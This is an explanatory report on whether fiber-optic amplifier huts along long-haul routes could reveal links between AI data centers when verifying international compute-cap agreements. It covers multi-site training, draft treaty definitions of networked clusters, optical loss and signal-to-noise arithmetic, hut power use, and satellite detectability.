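# Amplifier Huts on Long-Haul Fiber Routes as Signs of Links Between AI Sites

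## Links between AI sites and why an agreement would need to find them

An amplifier hut is a small powered building beside a long-distance fiber-optic cable. Light fades as it travels through the cable, so on long routes equipment in the huts boosts it every 80 to 100 km or so. Short links need no huts. Telephone and internet companies have built them for decades. The huts now matter to people who think about rules for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI companies have begun to use fiber to join data centers in different cities and states and run them as one machine. A government that wanted to know which data centers work together could look for the huts between them.

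Links between AI sites matter because of proposals for international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. In training, a program reads large amounts of data and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model performs well. Training runs on thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A cap on the size of each site seems simple because inspectors can count chips and visit the buildings that hold them, but it works only as long as a large training run needs a large site.

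### One training run, several sites

Large training runs have already outgrown single buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster whose designers assumed that so many chips would fill several data-center buildings. The buildings were near one another, and the top layer of network switches in each was connected directly to the top layer in every other. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs were outpacing the power and space of any single facility, and announces a dedicated network joining the company's new AI data center in Atlanta to a sister site in Wisconsin. The two sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*.

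The simplest way to divide a training run among sites is data parallelism. Every site holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. For each batch, a site works out how each parameter should change (the full list of changes is the gradient) and sends the result to the other sites. The sites combine their gradients and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. The traffic between sites therefore depends on the size of the model and how often the sites exchange results, and hardly at all on how much data each site reads.

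Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity and joined by 4,800 km of fiber. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each batch would take about five seconds, and Epoch AI allows another quarter of a second for the sites to exchange gradients, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link carrying 6 petabits per second would transmit it in about 190 milliseconds, plus 24 milliseconds for light to travel the route. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the price of the data-center buildings.

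Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get the power. Links between sites add points of failure, make the software harder to write, and require many permits when construction crosses state lines. A developer under no restriction spreads out when the local grid can't supply enough power, but one trying to stay below a legal size limit would have a different reason to spread out and would probably put up with more inconvenience.

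### Fibers, wavelengths and classes of link

An optical fiber is a hair-thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. Many transmitters can share a strand if each uses its own wavelength, in effect its own color. Traffic usually takes one strand in each direction, so engineers count fibers in pairs. They measure capacity in gigabits (billions of bits), terabits (trillions) or petabits (thousands of trillions) per second, abbreviated Gbit/s, Tbit/s and Pbit/s. A good office internet connection might carry 10 Gbit/s.

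*Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks* (Xenos, 2026), a talk for the equipment maker Ciena, describes a real link between AI sites as having hundreds of fiber pairs, each carrying 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s, or 51.2 Tbit/s in total. Epoch AI assumed the same figures per pair, so its 6 Pbit/s link needs about 120 pairs. Better transmitters can increase the capacity of a pair, and Xenos gives 76.8 Tbit/s for one design on routes of about 100 km. That is only 50% more, so operators still need many pairs to reach petabits per second.

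Xenos sorts links by length. Campus links run 10 to 20 km and join neighboring buildings or sites. Metro links run about 100 km, across a city and its surroundings. Backbone links run 2,000 km or more over land, and submarine cables run 10,000 km or more.

In October 2026, the cloud company WhiteFiber began selling two data centers 83 km apart as a single AI cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The metro link between them uses 12 strands of "dark" fiber, which is fiber that has been laid but is not in use. An earlier test of the link reached 111.2 Tbit/s on part of the available spectrum, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, according to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber's Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*. Light in glass needs about 0.83 milliseconds to travel that distance there and back, so distance alone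 accounts for almost all of the delay. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a network for five US data centers that will span more than 3,400 km. Its engineers sent 57.6 Tbit/s through a single fiber pair over 300 km.

Engineers call a network that makes several sites behave as one training cluster a scale-across network. Xenos's list has a wide gap between 100 km and 2,000 km, and much of the new construction may fall into it. Cignal AI's *New Capabilities and Solutions for DCI* forecasts that companies will connect the nearest pairs of sites first, and that routes of around 500 km will become typical once those run out. A route that long would ordinarily need several amplifier sites, while a campus link can work without any.

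### Why a cap on each site is not enough

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) gives the standard illustration of the problem. Its authors, Scher and Thiergart, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 H100s, Nvidia data-center GPUs that policy writers use as a unit of measurement. A regulator could easily spot a single site of that size, but the same chips could be split among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart count some 500 data centers worldwide that already exceed 10 megawatts. They think a state could hide the 5,000-chip sites. They add that if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, a government set on cheating could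 easily afford the difference.

Other writers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to stay under a reporting limit. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) separate two versions that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several sites that it owns or rents. In decentralized training, many contributors pool their machines over the ordinary internet with nobody in charge. Amplifier huts can be a sign only of distributed training, where somebody might build or lease a link for the purpose.

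So a limit on the size of a site binds only if the links between sites are themselves limited, or at least known. MIRI's draft treaty tries to write this into law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require any group of chips with more than the power of 16 H100s to sit in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. To decide what counts as one group, the draft defines a "networked cluster". Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of these tests:

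- they are in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between the separate machines that hold them exceeds 25 Gbit/s;
- somebody has networked them to work on a job together.

Two rooms in different cities with ten H100s each are below the limit separately, but a 100 Gbit/s line between them makes them one cluster of 20, which the owner must declare. The draft also forbids owners from networking unmonitored chips into a cluster above the limit, and requires governments to list the interconnects of every declared cluster and update the list at least every 90 days.

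The 25 Gbit/s threshold is a compromise. Scher and colleagues wanted it high enough that ordinary people would not cross it by accident, and connections outside data centers are slower than that. They also wanted it low enough to make training across many small, unmonitored groups of chips difficult. By their estimates, sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, the size above which the draft bans training runs. A hundred such groups would need about a week if the links between them caused no delay.

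One wavelength on a modern fiber link carries 32 times the 25 Gbit/s threshold, and a full fiber pair carries about 2,000 times as much. An illegal link under this definition could therefore use a small fraction of the capacity of a cable that also carries bank records and television, or it could fill a trench with hundreds of new fibers. An outside observer is far more likely to notice the second kind.

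Inspectors have an easier job inside a building, where they can see the cables that leave it and restrict what passes through them. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* is part of a line of work on such limits, which would leave a group of chips enough outside bandwidth to answer users' questions but too little to exchange gradients. But inspectors would need access to the site, and a cheater would not declare it. Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in tracking chips from the factory onward, since few plants can make them. If every chip were accounted for, finding secret links would matter much less. Evidence of links gathered from outside is most useful when some chips have escaped tracking or one government doubts another's declarations.

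### The claim that fiber construction is easy to track

Some analysts think the links would be hard to hide. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say fears that multi-site training would defeat regulation are overstated, mainly because only around a dozen companies own enough computing power, however they distribute it. The article adds that even if a developer made each site small enough to escape notice, joining the sites would take huge amounts of fiber cable, and hence "large construction projects that would also be easy to track".

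A link like the one in Epoch AI's example requires 4,800 km of digging, at about $53,000 per kilometer, mostly along major highways and through many jurisdictions. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. Projects of that size leave a record of contracts and permits, and their crews are visible from the road.

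The argument is weakest where it infers construction from huge amounts of cable, because much of the cable already exists. Kryś and colleagues point to the large stock of dark fiber across the United States, and WhiteFiber's link runs on it. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* puts the dedicated AI network at 120,000 miles of fiber, some of it new and some bought years earlier for other uses. The mileage is also a poor guide to how much digging was done, since the industry usually counts each strand separately. Along a single 700-mile route, 120,000 fiber miles would come to about 170 strands, which fit easily in one cable.

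Developers may also come to need less capacity. In low-communication training, each site makes many updates on its own, perhaps a hundred, before synchronizing with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that a Google team used a method of this family to train a model of 12 billion parameters across four US regions on 2 to 5 Gbit/s, a rate that existing connections between data centers can supply. This is well below the 25 Gbit/s in MIRI's draft. The draft's third test would still cover the run because the chips were working on one job, but inspecting the cable would not establish what the chips were doing.

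Twelve billion parameters is small by current standards. If traffic grew in proportion to the model's size and the sites exchanged results just as often, Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would need 12 to 30 Tbit/s, which fits on one fiber pair. Douillard's result does not establish that the method works at that size, but it is a reason not to treat 120 pairs as a fixed requirement. Transformer itself warned that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, needs fewer exchanges between chips and might remove the need for big fiber projects.

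Amplifier huts support a narrower version of the claim, which may be more reliable. Old fiber needs amplification over long distances just as new fiber does, so a link that involves no digging may still depend on powered equipment at fixed points along the route. Short links don't need this equipment, so a minimum-distance rule would require AI sites to be at least a stated distance apart or count as one facility under the cap. That distance would be long enough that any direct fiber between separately counted sites needed amplifier sites, which inspectors could look for.

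Whether that would work depends on two questions. Do amplifier sites reveal long links between AI sites, given that thousands of ordinary links use them too? If they do so only some of the time, should a rule about distance rely on them?

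## Why long links need amplifier sites, and how far apart

Amplifier sites can reveal long links only if the links need them, and links built with ordinary fiber and equipment do. The distance between sites follows from how quickly the fiber dims light and how much noise an amplifier adds when it brightens the light again, and both can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

### How fast the light fades

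Engineers measure loss in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for the ratio between two powers. A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the light, 20 dB a hundredth and 30 dB a thousandth. The scale is convenient because losses along a route can be added together.

Ordinary glass fiber loses about 0.2 dB per kilometer. Saber, Guo and Jiang (2026), in *Per-Channel Launch-Power Optimization in Hollow-Core Fiber Systems*, use 0.20 dB/km in their model of glass fiber, and *Wideband AR-HCF Transmission Under Variable Network Traffic* (2026) uses 0.21. At 0.2 dB/km, the fraction of light left after *d* kilometers is 10<sup>−0.02*d*</sup>:

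- 80 km costs 16 dB and leaves about 2.5% of the light.
- 100 km costs 20 dB and leaves 1%.
- 200 km costs 40 dB and leaves one part in 10,000.
- 500 km costs 100 dB and leaves one part in ten billion.

A typical transmitter puts about a thousandth of a watt into the fiber for each wavelength (0 dBm, or 0 decibels relative to one milliwatt). A 400 Gbit/s signal changes its state about 60 billion times a second, and each state, called a symbol, starts out with roughly 130,000 photons. About 3,300 of them are left after 80 km, and 13 after 200 km. After 500 km, the receiver would get one photon for every 77,000 symbols, or about half a million bits of data. Ten times the laser power would add only 50 km of reach.

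### Amplifying the light and regenerating the signal

The usual remedy is an erbium-doped fiber amplifier. It contains a coil of fiber, some meters long, with erbium ions in its core. A pump laser shines into the coil and raises the ions to a higher energy level. When a photon of the data signal passes an excited ion, it triggers the ion to release a second photon with the same wavelength, phase and direction, and both can trigger more. Lasers work by the same process, called stimulated emission. To make up for the loss over 80 km of fiber, the coil has to turn each photon into about 40.

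Erbium amplifies wavelengths around 1,550 nanometers, where glass is also clearest. All the wavelengths in that band go through the coil together, so one amplifier can boost 64 signals at once. Juniper Networks' *Optical Inline Amplifier Description* covers a stand-alone unit of this kind, which boosts traffic in both directions, needs only one 150-watt power supply and is typically 80 to 100 km from the next. An amplifier site, also called an in-line amplifier (ILA) site, is a place on the route where such amplifiers operate, and it may have one or more huts. A span is the stretch of fiber between two neighboring amplification points.

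An amplifier copies the light along with any noise and distortion. Regeneration removes these by turning the light into an electrical signal, working out which bits it carried, and sending them out again from a new laser. However, every wavelength needs its own equipment. A fiber pair with 64 wavelengths would need 128 transceivers (modules that both send and receive), one facing each way for each wavelength. In *400G, 800G, and Terabit Pluggable Optics*, a talk for the equipment maker Cisco, Nowell and Roberts (2026) give a power draw of just under 30 watts for a long-reach 800 Gbit/s module. The full set would therefore draw nearly 4 kilowatts, compared with at most 150 watts for Juniper's amplifier.

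So operators have a strong reason to regenerate signals only when noise makes it necessary, which should now be rare on land. Cisco sells 800 Gbit/s modules that reach more than 1,000 km over amplified fiber, and Nowell and Roberts put the range of such modules more broadly at 100 km to more than 3,000 km. In *133-Tbps 1040-km (13×80 km) Lumped-Amplified Transmission*, Shimizu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) at the Japanese telecom company NTT went well beyond commercial capacity at a similar distance. They sent light through an 80 km fiber 13 times and re-amplified it after each pass, which reproduces the losses of a 1,040 km route. The fiber carried 133 Tbit/s on 147 wavelengths without regeneration. The experiment used wavelength bands that ordinary sites don't amplify, so it shows what amplifiers can do rather than what operators have installed. A link of about 1,100 km, like the one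 between Microsoft's sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, could probably run end to end on amplifiers alone.

The equipment an inspector finds along a modern route rarely decodes the traffic. An amplifier works the same way whether the signal carries training gradients or television.

### Why noise keeps the sites close together

Amplifiers add noise, so sites must be much closer together than they would be if amplifiers were perfect. Excited erbium ions release some photons spontaneously, and the rest of the coil amplifies this stray light along with the data. The next amplifier boosts the noise that reaches it and adds more. The link depends on the optical signal-to-noise ratio (OSNR) at the far end, which is the signal power divided by the noise power within a standard 12.5 GHz slice of the spectrum.

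The ratio is easy to estimate for a chain of *N* equal spans. Suppose each span loses *L* decibels and the amplifier at its end makes up exactly that loss. The noise the amplifier adds is the product of its gain, the energy of one photon, the 12.5 GHz bandwidth, and a factor that describes how far the amplifier falls short of perfection. That factor, in decibels, is the noise figure *F*. Theory puts its floor near 3 dB for a strong amplifier, and Saber and colleagues assume 4.5 dB at the best wavelengths and as much as 4 dB more at the worst. The photon energy times the bandwidth comes to 1.6 billionths of a watt, or −58 dBm. *N* amplifiers add *N* times the noise of one. Dividing the launch power *P* by the total noise, and writing everything in decibels, gives a rule of thumb:

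**OSNR = 58 + *P* − *L* − *F* − 10 log<sub>10</sub> *N***

*Making OSNR Measurements in a Modulated DWDM Signal Environment*, a guide from the test equipment maker Keysight, has the same formula with the 58 written as a logarithm.

Each decibel of span loss *L* lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by one decibel, while the number of spans matters only through its logarithm. Doubling the length of every span halves the number of amplifiers, which gains 3 dB, but it also adds 20 dB of loss if the spans start at 100 km. A link with a few long spans therefore performs much worse than one with many short spans.

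The table shows this calculation for a 1,000 km route with 0 dBm per wavelength and a noise figure of 5 dB. The last column gives the highest data rate a perfect receiver could get from one wavelength at 60 billion symbols per second, calculated with Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. Real equipment achieves less.

| Span length | Spans | Loss per span | 10 log *N* | OSNR | Ceiling per wavelength |
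|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 20 | 10.0 dB | 13.0 dB | 30 dB | about 920 Gbit/s |
| 77 km | 13 | 15.4 dB | 11.1 dB | 26.5 dB | about 790 Gbit/s |
| 100 km | 10 | 20.0 dB | 10.0 dB | 23 dB | about 650 Gbit/s |
| 125 km | 8 | 25.0 dB | 9.0 dB | 19 dB | about 500 Gbit/s |
| 200 km | 5 | 40.0 dB | 7.0 dB | 6 dB | about 100 Gbit/s |

Lengthening the spans from 100 km to 200 km removes five of the nine sites along the route but cuts capacity by more than 80%. Shortening them from 77 km to 50 km adds seven sites for about 17% more capacity. The sensible range lies between these extremes, but the formula alone doesn't determine the best spacing, which also depends on the cost of a site relative to another fiber pair and on the length of the whole route.

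### Why more power doesn't help

Launching 50 times as much light would not make up the 17 dB by which the 200 km design falls short of the 100 km design, although the formula implies it would. Strong light slightly changes the refractive index of the glass fiber it passes through (the Kerr effect), so each signal disturbs its own phase and the phase of its neighbors. The neighbors' data is unpredictable to the receiver, so the disturbance behaves like extra noise, and it grows with the cube of the power.

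The signal-to-noise ratio is roughly *P* / (*A* + *C* *P*<sup>3</sup>), where *P* is the signal power, *A* is the amplifier noise, and *C* is a constant for how strongly the fiber distorts the signal. The ratio rises with power to a peak, then falls. At the peak, the amplifier noise is twice the distortion. Doubling the power from there increases the distortion eightfold and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 40%.

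Saber and colleagues modeled an 800 km glass link with ten 80 km spans and 80 wavelengths. They calculated that doubling the power of the weakest wavelength would improve it by only 0.16 dB and worsen a neighboring wavelength by 0.30 dB. Operators therefore have to plan the power of all the wavelengths together, with little room for adjustment.

The same reasoning shows how much an operator could recover on the 200 km design by raising the launch power. Its amplifier noise is 17 dB higher than that of the 100 km design, and its distortion is 3 dB lower if distortion builds up in proportion to the number of spans. The best launch power is then about 7 dB higher, which still leaves the signal-to-noise ratio about 10 dB below that of the best 100 km design. This reduces the deficit from fiftyfold to tenfold, but the link still loses most of its capacity. The distortion arises in the glass, so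 hollow-core fiber, which guides light through air, largely avoids it.

### How the spacing settled at 80 to 100 km

GTE launched the first fiber network in 1977, according to a short history of amplifier sites by Meta engineers. American operators had 32,250 km of intercity fiber routes by 1985, 134,570 km by 1989 and 257,149 km by 1998. They laid the fiber along roads, railways and pipelines, and put up buildings along the way for signal repeaters. At first the buildings stood 30 to 40 km apart. Purer glass and better electronics soon increased the distance to 80 to 100 km, and Meta says it has largely stayed there.

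Early long-distance systems mostly used light at 1,310 nanometers, which fades nearly twice as fast in glass as light at 1,550. A 40 km stretch at 1,310 nanometers therefore loses about as much light as 80 km at 1,550. The 1998 network would have needed roughly 6,400 to 8,600 sites at the old spacing, and 2,600 to 3,200 at the modern spacing.

Spacing has not doubled again since. Most of the remaining loss in glass comes from light scattering off tiny irregularities that freeze into the fiber as it cools, and manufacturers can do little about them. Amplifiers and receivers did improve, but operators could use each decibel gained for either longer spans or more data, and they mostly chose data. In the table above, lengthening spans from 77 to 100 km reduces a wavelength's capacity by about a sixth. An operator that already owns a building every 80 km saves little by abandoning every other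 one and loses some of the capacity it sells.

Engineers now design new equipment around existing buildings. Shimizu and colleagues chose 80 km because land networks have spans of that length or more. *Establishing Quantum-Secured Channels in Large-Scale Optical Networks* (2024) proposes a new kind of secure link whose devices must fit into existing amplifier sites, with no new sites added. It puts the average distance between those sites at 80 to 100 km.

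The figure is still an average for a large country with long empty stretches. *Synergizing Hyper-accelerated Power Optimization and Wavelength-Dependent QoT-Aware Cross-Layer Design* (2024) models national backbones whose longest spans are 100 km in the United States, 80 km in Japan and 60 km in Spain. Submarine cables have repeaters 50 to 100 km apart, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Signal-to-noise ratio and Q factor*. An ocean crossing has far more spans than a land route, so the *N* term in the formula lowers the signal-to-noise ratio more, and shorter spans recover some of the loss.

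### How far a link runs with no amplifier site

Short links don't need amplifier sites, and the standards for current transceivers give a good idea of how short those links must be. OIF, an industry group whose members include carriers and equipment makers, publishes agreements that let modules from different companies work together. Its *Implementation Agreement 400ZR* (2024) covers 400 Gbit/s on a single wavelength and has a mode with no amplifier. In that mode, the transmitter must send at least −9 dBm and the receiver must work at −20 dBm, so the link can lose at most 11 dB.

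A loss budget of 11 dB would cover 55 km of bare fiber. Connectors, splices and safety margins use up part of that budget, and Juniper Networks rates its 400ZR module at under 40 km without amplifiers. Nowell and Roberts list a related 400 Gbit/s module, 400G ER1, at 45 km. The unamplified standard for 800 Gbit/s, 800LR, which OIF released in 2025, covers up to 10 km. A newer Ethernet project includes 800 Gbit/s links of 10 to 40 km.

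These distances partly reflect design choices. According to a 2022 presentation to IEEE, the association that writes the Ethernet standards, the designers of 400ZR thought the unamplified mode would serve a niche and did not try to increase its loss budget. The presentation estimates that an 800 Gbit/s link with a 0 dBm transmitter could tolerate 21 dB of loss, which would allow 105 km of bare fiber, and less in practice.

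Running without amplifiers also uses a lot of fiber, because each fiber in these modes carries a single wavelength. To combine many wavelengths, an operator needs filters at both ends, and the 400ZR agreement allows each filter to lose up to 6.5 dB. Two filters at that limit would lose 13 dB, more than the 11 dB budget. At one 800 Gbit/s wavelength per pair, the 6 Pbit/s link in Epoch AI's example would need 7,500 fiber pairs instead of about 120. That many pairs is conceivable between neighboring buildings on a campus, but hard to imagine between cities.

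The more practical arrangement puts an amplifier in the data center at each end, one to boost the combined wavelengths as they leave and one to boost them as they arrive. The 400ZR agreement sets a minimum reach of 80 km for this mode and describes it as suitable for links of 120 km or less. OIF's *Implementation Agreement for 800ZR Coherent Interfaces* (2024) covers the same 80 to 120 km at 800 Gbit/s and has no unamplified mode.

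| Type of link | Amplifiers | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 800LR (800 Gbit/s) | none | up to 10 km |
| 400ZR, unamplified (400 Gbit/s) | none | under 40 km |
| 400G ER1 (400 Gbit/s) | none | 45 km |
| 400ZR and 800ZR | only at the ends | 80 to 120 km |
| 800G ZR+ (800 Gbit/s) | at the ends and along the route | over 1,000 km |

The OSNR formula explains the 120 km limit. A single 120 km span loses 24 dB, so with 0 dBm launched and a 5 dB noise figure, the OSNR at the receiver is 29 dB. The agreements require receivers to work at 26 dB for 400ZR and 27 dB for 800ZR, which leaves 2 or 3 dB for splices, aging cable and other problems. At 150 km the OSNR falls to 23 dB, too low for either type. A single span can be longer than the spans of a 1,000 km route because the signal passes through only one significant source of noise instead of ten or more.

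The modules also have a limit that amplifiers don't remove. Different wavelengths travel at slightly different speeds in glass, so pulses spread out with distance, and the receiver has to correct the spreading. Both agreements require receivers to correct as much spreading as typical fiber produces over about 140 km. Modules for longer routes correct far more, so an operator who wanted a single span longer than 120 km would start with those. The operator could also use Raman amplification, in which the transmission fiber itself acts as the amplifier, or place erbium fiber along the route and power it with light sent from the end. Ordinary 400ZR and 800ZR links use neither.

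WhiteFiber's 83 km cluster is well within the range of these ordinary modules, so the link between its two data centers does not physically need a powered building along the way.

### How many sites a long link needs

Beyond that range, the number of sites is easy to count. A cable of length *D* with spans no longer than *S* needs at least ⌈*D*/*S*⌉ spans, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The last amplifier sits inside the data center at the receiving end, so it doesn't need a site of its own:

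**sites along the route = ⌈*D*/*S*⌉ − 1**

| Cable length | With 80 km spans | With 100 km spans |
|---|---|---|
| 80 km | 0 | 0 |
| 150 km | 1 | 1 |
| 500 km | 6 | 4 |
| 1,000 km | 12 | 9 |

The formula works well for long routes but is unreliable near the threshold. It gives one site for an 83 km link with 80 km spans, although an 800ZR link of that length needs none. Between 80 and 120 km, an observer can't tell from distance alone whether a link needs an amplifier site.

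*D* is the length of the cable, which follows roads and railways and is always longer than the straight line on a map. Two data centers 100 km apart may have 130 km of cable between them, which is long enough to need an amplifier site. The formula gives only a minimum number of sites for Microsoft's link between Atlanta and Wisconsin. A 1,100 km cable would need 10 sites with 100 km spans or 13 with 80 km spans, and the real cable must be longer. Operators also place huts where they can get land and electricity, so spans are uneven, and a route whose longest span is 100 km will usually have more sites than the formula predicts.

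## What an amplifier site contains and how it grows with capacity

Microsoft's link between Atlanta and Wisconsin probably passes through a dozen or more amplifier sites. An outsider could trace the link by finding those sites only if they are recognizable. Judging whether the link has enough capacity for AI training would also require higher-capacity links to have visibly larger sites.

### Inside the fence

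The huts at an amplifier site are windowless and stand in a fenced yard. A typical site has a plot of about an acre, a compound of roughly 100 by 100 feet (30 by 30 m), and huts of 24 by 36 feet (7.3 by 11 m), according to *ILAs*, a set of answers from Network Connex, which builds such sites. A compound often holds several huts. Builders fit out as much of the interior as they can beforehand, truck the hut to a concrete pad and lower it into place with a crane, according to the Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber for Breakfast Week 7*. Once installed, the huts are unmanned, as stated in permit applications such as AECOM's *Special Land Use Permit (SLUP) Application* (2026) for a site near Atlanta.

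The first huts were built like small telephone exchanges, with a concrete or timber-framed shell and a chain-link fence. The design has changed so little that Meta thinks a technician from 1990 could find their way around one today without much difficulty.

The cable enters the hut from underground, and technicians splice each strand they want to use onto a short fiber with a connector that plugs into an amplifier. The amplifier boosts the light and sends it into the next stretch of cable. Each amplifier sits on a shelf in a steel rack about as tall as a person. Engineers measure shelf height in rack units (RU) of 44 mm, and a full rack has about 40 RU. Network Connex mostly works with cables of 864 strands, far more than most huts can amplify.

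The equipment runs on direct current at −48 volts, a standard inherited from telephone exchanges. Rectifiers convert the alternating current from the grid. Batteries, traditionally lead-acid, are connected to the same circuit, so they take over at once if the grid fails and have to last only until a diesel generator starts. A long route needs this backup because its amplifiers work in series, and Meta points out that one failed site takes down the whole route between two cities.

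Air conditioners on the outside walls blow cold air into the room through large fans, without ducts. Remote staff can monitor the power, cooling, fire alarms and signal. The huts contain no AI chips. Michael Thomas, who runs hut construction at Network Connex, says any power a hut used for computing would reduce the number of fibers it could amplify.

### How much electricity a site uses

Meta gives the best public figures for power. A rack of amplifier equipment used to draw 600 to 800 watts and now draws 2 to 4 kilowatts. North American sites typically use 2.5 to 3 times as much electricity as the equipment (a ratio called power usage effectiveness), and most of the extra goes to cooling. Ciena says cooling takes as much as 70 percent of a site's power in some cases, which would put the ratio above 3.

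Meta's own new design has 24 racks. The table multiplies these figures out and adds the smaller hut that Nokia's *Optical line system evolution for the AI era* calls typical, with one rack and at most 3 kW. Nokia does not specify whether the 3 kW includes cooling, and the table assumes it doesn't.

| Hut | Equipment | Whole hut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rack, 3 kW | 3 kW | 8 to 9 kW |
| 24 racks, 600–800 W each | 14 to 19 kW | 36 to 58 kW |
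| 24 racks, 2–4 kW each | 48 to 96 kW | 120 to 290 kW |

The power in the middle row is about what 35 to 50 American homes use. The bottom row is an upper estimate because operators rarely fill every rack. Meta also wants to bring the ratio below 1.5, which would cut the total to between 72 and 144 kW.

The smallest of the 23 AI sites in Epoch AI's example draws 300 megawatts, about a thousand times as much as the busiest hut in the table. A single rack of the Nvidia servers in that example draws 132 kilowatts, more than all the equipment in a full modern hut. Analysts can look for a large AI site by its electricity supply, but that method would not distinguish an amplifier hut from a supermarket or a large farm.

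### What shows from above

In the sharpest commercial satellite images, each pixel covers a square about 30 cm on a side. At that resolution, a 24 by 36 foot hut covers about 24 by 37 pixels, and its compound about 100 by 100. An analyst could see the roof, the pad, the fence, the access road and probably the generator. *A Reproducible Method for Mapping Electricity Transmission Infrastructure* (2024) cites earlier research that put the resolution needed for small infrastructure such as transformers at 0.25 to 1 meter, and a hut is larger than most transformers.

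Free images are also good enough, at least in the United States. The Department of Agriculture photographs the country from aircraft at about 0.6 meters per pixel, which would show the hut as 12 by 18 pixels. *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping* (2025) describes a plan to run a detection program over 11,085 of these images to count the large components in American substations. That project starts from a list of known substation coordinates. An inspector looking for an undeclared link has no such list and would have to find the huts first.

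Huts are harder to find without a list, and general-purpose maps of the world's buildings wouldn't help much. *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such maps with reference outlines of buildings in 135 places. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of real buildings a map includes with the share of its buildings that are real. A perfect map scores 1, and the best map of individual outlines had a median score of 0.79. The maps made of grid cells did better where buildings stood close together, but huts tend to stand alone in the countryside. Small outlines made up a disproportionate share of the buildings the maps wrongly included, and a hut covers about 80 square meters, toward the small end of the range studied.

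Many of the study's reference areas are in poorer countries, so its scores may not apply to the American Midwest. Two of the three maps that outline individual buildings are based mainly on images from 2019 and 2020, so they would miss any hut built for the recent growth in AI.

A hut that is visible in a satellite image may still be hard to recognize. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested how well AI models trained on satellite images could classify ten kinds of infrastructure. The best model scored 0.85 on airports and 0.78 on data centers. No model scored above 0.39 on transmission substations or 0.33 on distribution substations, although substations have distinctive rows of equipment in the open air. A hut is a plain box that, from above, could be a pumping station, a pipeline control building or the equipment shelter for a phone mast, so software would probably do worse on huts than on substations.

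Software that flags possible amplifier huts doesn't need to be very accurate, because amplifier sites are spaced predictably. Suppose a 1,100 km route runs through country with ten buildings per square kilometer, and an inspector searches a strip 1 km wide. That strip holds about 11,000 buildings, of which 10 to 13 are at amplifier sites with one hut each. If the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would produce about 110 false alarms, which a person could check in an afternoon. The real huts would be 80 to 100 km apart, which would help the inspector pick them out. This works only if the inspector knows roughly where the cable runs.

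Thermal images add little. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) discusses HotSat-2, a new commercial satellite that takes thermal images by day and night at 3.5 meters per pixel. A hut would cover about two pixels by three. An older 24-rack hut turns almost all its electricity into heat, but that is 36 to 58 kW, less than the roughly 80 kW of sunlight that falls on its roof at noon on a clear summer day. Night images would give better contrast. HotSat-2 also works at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, while objects near room temperature emit most strongly at around 10. Warm pixels would at best suggest that a building was in use, and a heated barn would also produce them.

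A site may be easiest to notice during construction, with a crane and concrete trucks in a field. Meta has been developing a hut that would shorten that period. It is made of plastic panels reinforced with glass fiber, light enough for two people to handle, and would arrive in a flat pack on an ordinary truck. Crews would put up the hut and its contents in three or four days, without a crane and with little concrete where the soil allowed. Meta also imagines keeping 500 in stock. It wants to cut costs and build faster, but a site built within days could easily be finished between one satellite image and the next.

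### Why power limits the number of fiber pairs

An amplifier works the same way for any kind of traffic, so the remaining clue to a site's purpose is its size. Amplifying the hundred or more fiber pairs of a link between AI sites takes much more equipment than a typical telephone company ever installed in one place.

The 64 wavelengths on each fiber pair occupy two neighboring parts of the spectrum, the C band and the L band, and each band needs its own erbium amplifier in each direction. The hut also needs instruments that check the power of each wavelength, equalizers that even out the differences, and test gear that sends pulses down the fiber to locate breaks.

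This equipment takes up little space, so a hut runs out of power before it runs out of room. Cisco's conventional in-line amplifier for both bands occupies three rack units, so four of them, enough for four pairs, would take up less than a third of a rack. According to a summary of a Cisco executive's talk, published by Cignal AI, an old 3 kW hut can support four or five fiber pairs, which comes to 600 to 750 watts per pair. The summary was partly AI-generated, but Nokia's white paper independently gives the same 3 kW limit.

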